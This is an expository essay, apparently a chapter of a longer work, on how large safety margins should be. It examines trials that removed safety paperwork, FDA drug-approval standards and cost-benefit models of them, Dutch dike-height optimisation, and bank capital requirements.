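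### What happened when companies removed it

The obvious way to settle such disagreements is to remove an activity and see what changes. Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, did this with "Take 5" cards on an Australian infrastructure project with 30 to 40 workers a day. A Take 5 is a short form on which workers tick off general precautions and list hazards before starting a task.

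The researchers first watched the site for three months. Managers then enforced the cards, made them optional, banned them, and made them optional again. Workers had been handing in about 100 cards a month, but under enforcement they handed in 101 a day. They handed in around ten a day in the optional periods, and managers recorded none during the ban.

Throughout the study, a researcher noted signs of care, such as workers checking equipment, looking out for others or adapting to the ground. Havinga and colleagues found no difference between the phases on any of these measures. They never saw anyone change a plan because of a card, though they saw workers change plans for other reasons, such as going back for a different tool after looking at the site. Most workers filled in their cards before they reached the job, some days ahead, and one offered to do a card "blind".

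Many workers still defended the cards, but only as useful for other people or for riskier tasks. People doing those riskier tasks did not find them helpful either. During the ban, a crew facing an unfamiliar and risky job filled them in anyway to "cover their ass". When pipes later fell from a crane, site managers told the same crew to start filling in cards again, for the same reason. The cards had no other function at that point, so this was purely symbolic compliance.

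The trial measured behaviour rather than injuries, covered a single site, and relied on an observer who knew which phase was under way. It was also too short to show whether cards teach beginners anything. But card use changed so much that a substantial effect on everyday care would probably have shown up. The result also counts against some critics, such as Provan, who says clutter makes organizations less safe. Workers were no less careful when they had to complete ten times as many cards as in the optional periods.

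At five minutes each, 101 cards take more than eight hours, or about one worker's day. If that worker costs $100,000 a year and a life is valued at $14.2 million, permanent enforcement would have to prevent roughly one death every 142 years to cover its cost. American construction has roughly 10 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, so a site with 35 workers would expect only one every 286 years. To pay for themselves through lives saved, the cards would have to prevent twice as many deaths as the site would have. Preventing lesser injuries could still make them worthwhile. At the old rate of 100 a month, before managers enforced the rule, the cards cost only about $5,000 a year, so avoiding one serious injury every decade or so might have covered them.

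Evidence on injuries comes from supermarkets. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) followed 30 Australian stores for a year in three groups of ten. One group changed nothing. Another dropped every safety rule that the law did not require. The third dropped the same rules and also sent its managers to workshops on running safety themselves. Nineteen of the 20 stores allowed to stop using the company's monthly pack of safety checklists did so.

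Injuries that kept people off work fell significantly only in the stores that also had workshops. Oberg thinks the programme probably caused the fall but says she cannot prove it. No group had the workshops and kept the rules, so the workshops alone may account for the whole improvement. Ten stores have few serious injuries in a year, so chance could also explain much of the result. Woolworths funded her scholarship. The results give little support to the idea that removing rules by itself makes people safer.

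*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment at a German bakery chain. Staff reported how much time each in-store checklist took and how useful it was, and the firm then removed two of the worst-rated lists in a randomly chosen half of its stores. Sales rose and fewer store managers left, with no increase in measurable workplace problems. This is good evidence that staff can identify paperwork a business does not need. However, the study examined checklists as a way of monitoring workers, and missing an entry on a bakery checklist is seldom as dangerous as leaving a trench unsupported.

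In Queensland, the utility Logan Water and its contractor Downer tested simpler safety systems on water and sewerage projects. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports estimated savings of 20 per cent on site supervision and 5 per cent on the total cost of routine renewal work. It gives no injury figures to support its claim that the changes will not compromise safety. The trial also does not provide fully independent support for the other Australian trials, because Griffith University's Safety Science Innovation Lab, where several of the people who coined the term "safety clutter" worked, was also responsible for the Woolworths study, and Rae helped to run the Take 5 trial.

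A trial of this size could not show whether removing a measure leads to more deaths. If dropping it raised the American construction death rate by a fifth, researchers would need to follow more than 4 million workers in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Lim and colleagues therefore have reason to warn that companies that cut measures too freely may remove some that protect people.

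Logan Water allowed for this by varying how much of the safety system it removed. After a trial, it concluded that crews should stop using their version of the Take 5 card, but that permits for dangerous work still have a place. New or complex projects can keep the full system. The most simplified version is only for routine work by contractors with a strong history and mature safety practices of their own, where a mistake is likely to do the least harm.

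## New medicines: the harms of slow and of hasty approval

Unnecessary safety work mostly wastes time and money on building sites, but in medicine it can lead to deaths, because patients have to wait while a company gathers more evidence that its drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell. More testing makes the FDA less likely to approve a useless or dangerous drug, but good drugs then arrive later or not at all.

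The harm from such a delay is the benefit patients miss, and the simplest way to estimate it is to multiply the yearly benefit by the length of the delay. If a drug would save 1,000 people a year and the FDA takes two years longer than it needs to, 2,000 people die who could have lived. But people who make this calculation usually pick a drug that turned out to work. When the FDA had to decide, it could not tell that drug apart from others that would fail. If the drug had only an even chance of working, the expected loss from waiting was 1,000 lives, and the extra testing might also have spared patients a useless treatment.

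### Who gets the blame

Drug regulators face the same imbalance as the official who sets the parcel scanner. Patients injured by a bad drug can complain, but those who would have recovered on a delayed one seldom know it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count. The economist Milton Friedman argued that even well-meaning officials in this position will reject or delay too many good drugs.

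Regulators can also face pressure to approve drugs faster. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists, who knew exactly which drugs they were waiting for, surrounded the FDA's headquarters. And the victims of a bad drug can be hard to identify. Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that hardly any patient could tell whether the drug had caused theirs.

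### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide's victims were highly visible. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with missing limbs or other damage. The United States had only a few cases, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and refused to approve the drug.

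Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and Kelsey had used that requirement to stop thalidomide. The amendments' main new requirement was proof that a drug worked. They also ended the rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA had not objected within a set time.

Far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In his 1973 study, he tried to estimate what this decline had cost patients. Critics of the FDA still treat it as the first serious cost-benefit study of the agency, as *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) does.

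Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Before 1962, the number of new drugs had risen and fallen with the size of the market, so he assumed this relationship would have continued. He then valued the missing drugs by how much more than their price people would have paid for them. If a patient would pay $50 for a prescription that costs $20, the drug is worth $30 more to that patient than it costs.

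Peltzman weighed this loss against the money that people no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if many drugs had been useless before 1962, doctors should have tried them and then stopped prescribing them, and that this should have become less common once the FDA was screening for effectiveness. He saw little change in the pattern of sales, and concluded that the amendments had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, he put the net cost of the amendments at $300 million to $400 million a year. The magazine described this as preventable sickness and death, but Peltzman had inferred it from spending, not from counts of patients.

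The decline may also have had other causes. The discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s may have used up the easiest chemistry, and thalidomide probably made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Research also became less productive in Britain, which had no comparable law in the 1960s, but the fall there was smaller, which suggests that the amendments did cause a good part of the American decline. Their effect on the cost of developing a drug is less certain. Peltzman thought they had doubled it, whereas the Cato Institute reports a ten- to twentyfold rise from all causes between the early 1960s and 1976.

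Peltzman's estimate of the benefits of screening is weaker, because it relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few dozen of them can easily credit the drug for their recovery. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for decades, so he probably undervalued the screening, perhaps by a lot.

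### How much luck to tolerate

His study evaluates the law as a whole but doesn't help the FDA decide how much evidence to require for a particular drug. By convention, a company has to produce a trial result so good that a useless drug would match it by luck no more than 2.5 per cent of the time. The same figure applies whether the drug treats mild anaemia or pancreatic cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace such conventions to other industries, particularly manufacturing, and calculate what the figure should be for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States.

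One analysis models a trial in which half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or the existing treatment. It assumes beforehand that the drug is equally likely to help a little or to do nothing except cause side effects. Approving a useless drug exposes every patient with the disease to its side effects, a harm the analysis sets at 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting a working drug leaves every patient with the disease as it is. The analysis calculates that harm by adding a year's deaths to the disability that survivors suffer, then dividing by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. The result is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, which most patients live with for years.

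The trial has costs of its own. Some of its patients take a drug that may be useless, and every extra patient delays a good drug for everyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo then look for the trial size and the pass mark that make the total expected cost as low as possible. For a trial of a given size, the best pass mark is

*z* = *d*/2 − ln(*R*)/*d*

Here *z* is the pass mark, or how far the treated patients must outperform the others, in units of the typical chance difference between two such groups, and *d* is the average lead of a working drug in the same units. *R* is the harm of rejecting a working drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. If the two errors are equally harmful, ln(*R*) is zero and the pass mark is halfway between the average results of a useless drug and a working one. For pancreatic cancer, *d* is 2.83 and *R* is about 10, so the pass mark is about 0.6, compared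 with 1.42 if the errors were equally harmful and 1.96 by convention.

| Disease | Cost per patient of rejecting a working drug | Patients in each half of the trial | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
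| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| A conventional trial, for comparison | – | 1,345 | 2.5% | 10% |

Suppose companies test 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. The conventional trial in the last row would approve 45 good drugs and about one useless one, while the looser rule would approve 49 good drugs and 14 useless ones. On these figures, the four extra good drugs outweigh the thirteen extra useless ones, because missing a good drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one.

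In the published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculate that the optimal limit on the chance that an ineffective drug is approved is 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. They conclude that the FDA's standard limit of 2.5 per cent is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

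For prostate cancer, the model mainly supports testing drugs on more people. Its stricter approval threshold comes mostly from the larger trial, though the threshold also rises because side effects weigh slightly more than missed benefits. With so many patients in the country, it is worth running a trial large enough to reduce both false approvals and false rejections. If the trial had only the conventional 1,345 patients in each half, the same formula would give a false approval rate of about 4 per cent, which is looser than the FDA's.

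The pancreatic result depends heavily on the assumption that half the drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 per cent did, the best false-positive rate would be 51.2 per cent, so a useless drug would be more likely than not to pass. They don't give a figure for a lower share, although most late-stage trials in pancreatic cancer have failed. If only one drug in ten works, their formulas give about 4 per cent.

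They also count the rejection of a working drug as if it would have removed the whole burden of the disease, which drugs seldom do. Erlotinib, which the FDA approved for pancreatic cancer in 2005, lengthened median survival by about ten days. For a drug that relieved a tenth of the burden, the best rate would again be about 4 per cent, even if half the candidates worked. The model also leaves out money, though a useless cancer drug can cost a patient or an insurer a great deal. These problems invalidate the figure of 27.9 per cent, but not the argument that the pass mark should depend on the disease.

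### Deadlines and unconfirmed benefits

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and in return the agency promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. In 2008 the deadline was ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. KFF Health News reports in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

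Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues studied drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. The FDA rejected the finding and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, but Carpenter's team stood by it.

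If the pattern is real, it is evidence against deadlines more than against fast approval. The comparison group included drugs that reviewers had approved well before the deadline, presumably because the evidence was clear. The problems arose when reviewers ran out of time to resolve their questions.

In the same year, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues used drug sales to value the earlier access that the fees had brought, and arrived at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They calculated an extreme upper limit of 56,000 years of life lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The comparison favours faster review by a wide margin, but the two figures are not quite alike, because the gains are sums of money converted into years of life. The estimate of the gains, like Peltzman's, also rests on the assumption that people buy drugs because the drugs work.

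Hasty approval can also let through drugs that do nothing, which is harder to see than a safety scandal. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious diseases. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a company can get a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is supposed to predict a benefit, and then has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. For instance, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

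Surrogate measures can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors saw irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors as a warning of sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial later found that more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

In a 2024 paper in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed up 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, only 20 had shown a benefit to patients in a confirmatory trial. Companies had withdrawn ten, but the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, at least nine of them without evidence that patients lived longer or better. The drugs with no demonstrated benefit may not all be useless, since a trial can miss a small benefit.

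Regulators are slow to take a failed drug off the market. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. A permissive standard is much safer if the regulator can reverse its mistakes quickly, and the model behind the 27.9 per cent figure does not include such reversals.

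### From two trials to one

After 1962 the FDA normally asked for two convincing trials. On 18 February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the default would now be one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works. The law had not required two trials since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes.

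On paper this is a very large change. A useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of passing one trial at the usual pass mark, but only a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing two. A working drug with a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial has an 81 per cent chance of passing both. Even the strictest false-positive rate that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for any disease, 1.1 per cent, is far looser than 1 in 1,600, so by their reckoning two trials were too many for all 25 diseases. But their model does not account for the protection a second trial gives against problems other than bad luck, such as a careless investigator or an unusual group of patients. Makary and Prasad answered that one well-designed trial can now be enough, according to BioPharma Dive.

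The FDA had been moving this way for years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 the most common number of supporting studies has been one. The website Live in the Future cites an analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in which 21 of 210 new drugs approved from 2018 to 2021 had missed the main goal of a pivotal trial.

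Cancer specialists were already used to single trials, so the new default matters most for common long-term illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo found the least reason to relax standards for these illnesses. Under their model, one trial would be enough only if it were very large, and for diabetes the threshold for approval would also have to be stricter than usual.

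Many of the objections concerned procedure. Former FDA officials criticized how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The International Bar Association's *FDA’s Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* argues that a change this important required draft guidance and public comment. The choice of procedure soon mattered in practice. Makary left in May, and in July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some of the policies that Makary had announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*.

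Draft guidance on Bayesian trials, also from 2026, comes closer to what Isakov and colleagues wanted. Bayesian methods combine a trial's results with what researchers had reason to believe beforehand. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that, if the FDA agrees, a company may use a design that is not held to the usual limit on false approvals. That would let the FDA demand less where the disease is deadly and earlier evidence is strong. It also gives companies an incentive to interpret the earlier evidence optimistically. In the pancreatic cancer example, raising the assumed chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent nearly doubled the tolerated error.

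The case for flexibility is easier to make for rare diseases, which may have too few patients for an ordinary trial. If a disease has 200 known patients, a second trial might never happen. In February the FDA published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments tailored to individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). In October it announced a broader plan for more flexible reviews (Jensen, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026).

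The FDA's most extreme attempt to speed up approval was a programme in which Makary offered selected companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months, a much shorter deadline than those Carpenter worried about. Fierce Biotech's *Makary’s FDA reforms ‘continue to move forward’ despite leadership turmoil* describes the selection process as opaque. The FDA shelved the programme in November, according to RAPS's *This Week*. At the end of that month Sara Brenner became the third person to lead the agency in 2026. A large trial takes years, so a company planning one now cannot be sure which standard will apply when it finishes, and a cautious company may run two trials anyway.

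## Dutch dikes and bank capital: calculating how large a reserve should be

To find the best pass mark for a drug trial, Montazerhodjat and Lo had to guess how many drugs work. Dutch mathematicians had solved a similar problem for dikes sixty years earlier with much better data, because reliable tide records at Hook of Holland went back to 1888. Bank regulators try to make the same kind of calculation for the capital that protects depositors, but they have far less data.

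### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. It cost the country about 10 per cent of its annual output, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014).

Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded there, which was enough only until a higher one came. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder counted how often high tides had passed each level at Hook of Holland, and found that the frequency fell by a constant proportion with every extra centimetre. According to later work, raising the level by about 25 centimetres halves the chance that a tide will pass it. Nothing in the data suggested a maximum height, so no dike could be completely safe, and someone had to decide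 how much risk to accept.

The mathematician David van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, treated this as an insurance problem. Suppose engineers raise a dike by *X* metres. The work costs a fixed sum *I*₀, plus *k* for each metre. The yearly chance that the sea rises above the dike falls from its present value, *p*₀, to *p*₀ exp(−*αX*), where *α* measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. If the water does get over, it destroys everything behind the dike, worth *V*. The expected loss is therefore *Vp*₀ exp(−*αX*) a year. To pay for such losses for ever, a fund earning interest at a rate *δ* would need to hold the yearly loss divided by *δ*. The total cost is then

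*C* = *I*₀ + *kX* + *Vp*₀ exp(−*αX*)/*δ*

Raising the dike increases the second term and reduces the third. The total is lowest where the next centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves, as the marginal test requires. At that point *k* = *αVp*₀ exp(−*αX*)/*δ*, and solving for *X* gives the best increase in height:

*X*\* = (1/*α*) ln(*αVp*₀/(*δk*))

The fixed cost has dropped out, because it affects whether to raise the dike at all but not by how much.

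Van Dantzig used deliberately cautious numbers. The existing dikes could hold back 4.25 metres of water, and he put the yearly chance of a higher flood at 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. He took *α* as 2.6 per metre, *V* as 10 billion guilders and *k* as 42 million guilders per metre. For *δ* he used 2 per cent, which is the interest rate minus the rate at which the wealth behind the dikes was growing. With these values the formula gives an increase in dike height of 1.83 metres. The table shows the costs in millions of guilders, excluding the fixed cost.

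| Increase in height | Cost of raising | Expected future losses | Total | Yearly chance of flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.5 m | 21 | 518 | 539 | 1 in 970 |
| 1 m | 42 | 141 | 183 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 1.5 m | 63 | 38 | 101 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1.83 m | 77 | 16 | 93 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 2.5 m | 105 | 3 | 108 | 1 in 175,000 |
| 3 m | 126 | 1 | 127 | 1 in 640,000 |

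A 3-metre increase would be excessive. Each centimetre would cost 420,000 guilders, but the last would prevent only about 20,000 guilders of expected losses. Still, building too low is a much worse mistake than building too high. Building a metre below the best height adds 159 million guilders to the total cost, compared with 27 million for a metre above it. An engineer who is unsure of the numbers should therefore aim somewhat high.

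Even large mistakes in the inputs *V* and *p*₀ have a fairly small effect on the best height. If either is ten times larger, the best height rises by ln(10)/*α*, or 89 centimetres, at a cost of 37 million guilders. At the best height, the yearly chance of a flood is *δk*/(*αV*). This does not depend on *p*₀, so a coast with ten times the danger needs a higher dike but should end up with the same chance of flooding. A coast with ten times the wealth should end up with a tenth of the chance.

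### What the formula left out

Van Dantzig knew that several of his constants were poor estimates. The land was also sinking relative to the sea, by perhaps 70 centimetres a century including the settling of the dikes. In a fuller version of the model he allowed for this, set every doubtful constant to its most pessimistic reasonable value, and got a height of 6.73 metres. Since it was unlikely that all these pessimistic values were correct, he thought about 6 metres was safe enough.

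That pessimistic version also doubled *V* to allow for human lives and other things without a market price. With the 1953 figures, doubling the loss implies a value of roughly a million guilders per death, far more than van Dantzig thought anyone would accept as a general norm, yet it raises the dike by only 27 centimetres. He concluded that the government would have to choose the factor, because science could not supply it.

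His model also assumed that a dike fails only when water comes over the top, but a dike can also fail when water seeps underneath and washes out the sand. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* notes that river dikes designed for a water level expected once in 1,250 years often had about a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year. They had a large margin against overtopping but almost no margin against other causes of failure.

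Van Dantzig also wrongly brought the chance of flooding back to the same level after each round of work, although the wealth behind the dike would have grown in the meantime. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam and Morks, 2006) criticized the legal standards for resting on this incomplete method. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) argued that planners should keep the expected yearly loss within fixed bounds, which means reducing the chance of a flood as the country gets richer. Because every round of work has a fixed cost, they should do this in occasional large steps. Eijgenraam, Roos and colleagues (2017) proved that the best plan repeats in a regular cycle.

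### Three regions instead of the whole country

In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised the government to make the legal standards at least ten times stricter, because the population and economy had grown so much since 1953. The work would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion. The reasoning fits the formula, in which ten times the wealth justifies a tenth of the risk, but only where the old standard had been right. The original calculation was for the west of the country, and officials had extended the standards to other areas by judgement.

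Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, calculated the best standard for each region. Stricter standards were worth the money in only three: along the Rhine and Meuse, in parts of the Rotterdam area, and around Almere, a new city on reclaimed land. Elsewhere the existing standards were good enough. They estimated that raising standards only in those three regions would save €7.8 billion compared with the committee's plan, and that the three accounted for two-thirds of the plan's benefits. On those figures, a euro spent there did about four times as much good as a euro spent on the rest of the plan.

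The €7.8 billion is a saving compared with a proposal that had not become law, so no money was recovered. Still, this is the clearest case of an excessive margin so far, because the committee's critics shared its data and aim and could identify where more protection was worth the cost.

The government used their results in the law that took effect in 2017. It sets a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000, covering every way a dike can fail. Water authorities have until 2050 to comply. The law also limits the yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind the main dikes, even in thinly populated areas where a cost-benefit test would allow a higher risk.

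### A bank's protection against losses

Bank capital is mostly money that shareholders have put into a bank, together with profits the bank has kept. The bank lends this money out like any other, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Suppose a bank has lent £100 million, of which £92 million came from depositors and other lenders and £8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay £5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and depositors are safe, but a loss of £10 million would leave the bank owing more than it owns.

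Regulators usually express capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe mortgage counts at a fraction of its value and a risky loan at its full value or more. They distinguish core capital, made up of ordinary shares and retained profits, from the slightly broader Tier 1 capital.

More capital makes it less likely that banks fail together and stop lending. But shareholders demand a higher return than depositors, so a bank with more capital has higher costs and charges more for loans. Businesses then borrow and invest less. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) weighs these effects to find the level of capital that is best for long-run growth.

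The Bank of England's figures allow a rough calculation. One percentage point of extra capital is about £18 billion for the major British banks. In 2015 the Bank assumed that shareholders' money costs 10 percentage points a year more than debt, so the extra capital would cost £1.8 billion a year. It also estimated that a financial crisis costs the economy just under half a year's national output, or roughly £1.4 trillion today. If the cost to the banks is a fair measure of the cost to the economy, the extra point of capital is worth having as long as it reduces the yearly chance of a crisis by more than about 1 in 800.

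The effect of an extra percentage point of capital on a banking system's safety is too small to measure directly. Wemelsfelder had fifty years of tide records, but a country may have only two or three banking crises in a century, under different rules each time. Economists therefore have to combine data from many countries and rely on models to estimate the effect.

### Why reserves looked ample before 2008

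Before the crisis, international rules required Tier 1 capital of only 4 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and most banks held considerably more. No insured American bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and nearly all met the highest regulatory standard for capital. Loan losses were low, partly because rising house prices let borrowers in trouble sell or refinance. Since banks judged the risk of their loans by recent losses, these low losses also made their capital look larger relative to that risk.

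In the summer of 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval to use its own risk models, which reduced the capital it needed. In July it announced a 30 per cent higher dividend because it expected to have capital to spare. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money, and the government nationalized it the following February. Northern Rock ran into trouble because it could no longer borrow from financial markets, not because its mortgages had already gone bad, but more capital might have reassured its lenders.

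Northern Rock and its regulator had assumed that a reserve was not needed because it had not been used. Reason's point about clean accident records applies here too. Suppose one level of capital leaves a 1-in-100 chance of a crisis each year and a lower level leaves a 1-in-25 chance. The banks will go fifteen years without a crisis 86 per cent of the time with the higher level and 54 per cent of the time with the lower one. A regulator who has seen fifteen years without a crisis has learned very little about which level the banks have. Dutch engineers made the same mistake when they built dikes to the highest flood on record.

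Quiet years are even more misleading for banks than for dikes, because lenders who have had a decade without losses tend to make riskier loans, whereas a decade without floods does not raise the tide. The Bank of England later found that many of its warning signs would not have signalled danger until 2004 or later. It estimated that by 2007 British banks would have needed an extra buffer of 3.5 to 5 per cent on their domestic lending to absorb the coming losses without severely cutting credit.

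### The Bank of England's lower benchmark

After the crisis, regulators made banks hold much more capital. In 2015 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set a benchmark for the major British banks' Tier 1 capital requirements of about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets in normal times. In December 2025 it cut the benchmark to 13 per cent. The Committee estimates that about 11 per cent would be best if regulators could measure risk perfectly, and it adds 2 points to make up for gaps in measurement.

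The committee explained that some banks had become less important to the financial system and that new rules due in January 2027 would measure risk better. The change is smaller than it sounds, because actual requirements were already about 13.5 per cent and the new rules would have reduced them to about 13 anyway.

Lenders consider the benchmark too cautious because other reforms since the crisis have made banks safer. The committee already allowed for this in 2015, when it cut the requirement by about 5 percentage points, or £95 billion, because it expected the authorities to be able to close a failing bank in an orderly way. Britain managed this with the local arm of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but that was a small bank. That year, when Credit Suisse, one of the world's most important banks, collapsed, the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using the plan it had prepared.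 If the British plan for a big bank failed too, the benchmark would be much too low.

Some of the committee's own evidence also points towards more capital. Shareholders' money seems to have become cheaper relative to debt, which reduces the cost of protection. Average risk weights have fallen by 7.5 percentage points since 2016, so banks need about £60 billion less capital for the same volume of assets. The committee thinks this is mostly because banks have moved into safer business, which is probably largely true, but it accepts that banks may also be choosing assets to suit the rules. Without risk weighting, the major banks' capital fell from about 5.8 to 5.3 per cent of assets.

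There is also little sign that capital rules are holding back lending. The Bank found that mortgage margins were close to their pre-crisis level, and the major banks had returned around £90 billion to shareholders in three years. Banks that were turning away good borrowers for lack of capital would have had less reason to return so much of it.

A more persuasive complaint is that banks are reluctant to use their buffers, the part of their capital that regulators intend them to draw on in a downturn. During the pandemic they held back for fear of how investors and supervisors would react. They also keep about 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets on top of the requirements, partly to stay clear of the buffers. A reserve that banks won't use in an emergency provides little of the benefit of a safety margin, though they still bear most of its cost. Lending held up better during the pandemic where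 regulators formally released a buffer. Making more of the existing capital releasable in this way could support lending without weakening the banks.

### Estimates from 9 to 60 per cent

The Bank's staff found 14 studies since 2015 that estimate the best level of capital. The table shows some of these estimates, which the staff converted to core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. The Bank's own benchmark is 9.5 per cent on the same basis, excluding the allowance for gaps in measurement.

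| Area studied | Best level of core capital |
|---|---|
| 27 or so countries on the Basel Committee, which sets international standards | 9–11% |
| Euro area, lower study | 9.4–10.2% |
| Euro area, higher study | 16–31% |
| United States, lowest study | 10–12% |
| United States, study by the Minneapolis Fed | 22% |
| United States, highest study | 18.5–28.5% |
| Sweden | 25–60% |

The estimates depend mostly on how much output a crisis destroys, for how long, and how far other reforms have reduced the danger. Differences between countries explain only a little of the spread, since the estimates for the euro area alone range from 9.4 to 31 per cent. The cost of capital is not the main source of disagreement either. All five studies that assumed capital was expensive also assumed that crises do great damage, and four of them still arrived at much higher levels than the Bank's.

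Mathematics may also help explain why economists disagree so much more than dike engineers. An extra metre of dike makes a flood about 13 times less likely, so even a tenfold error in estimating the damage changes the best height by only 89 centimetres. The likelihood of bank losses probably falls more slowly as their size increases. If doubling a bank's capital makes losses only four times less likely to exhaust it, the same method gives a best reserve proportional to the cube root of the damage. A tenfold increase in the estimated damage then raises the best reserve from 10 per cent to nearly 22 per cent.

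The studies give little support to the view that capital requirements are far too high, since the Bank's benchmark is near the bottom of the range. The Bank also estimates that losses rise steeply when capital falls below the best range, much as they do when a dike is too low. That is a reason to choose a level in the middle of the range or higher, unless one is confident that the authorities can handle a big bank's failure.

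### The American proposals of 2026

American regulators had planned to raise bank capital requirements but now plan to cut them. Banking Dive reports that Michael Barr, then in charge of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, had proposed raising the largest banks' requirements by 19 per cent and later by 9 per cent. Critics argued that a big increase would make loans more expensive and put American banks at a disadvantage abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*.

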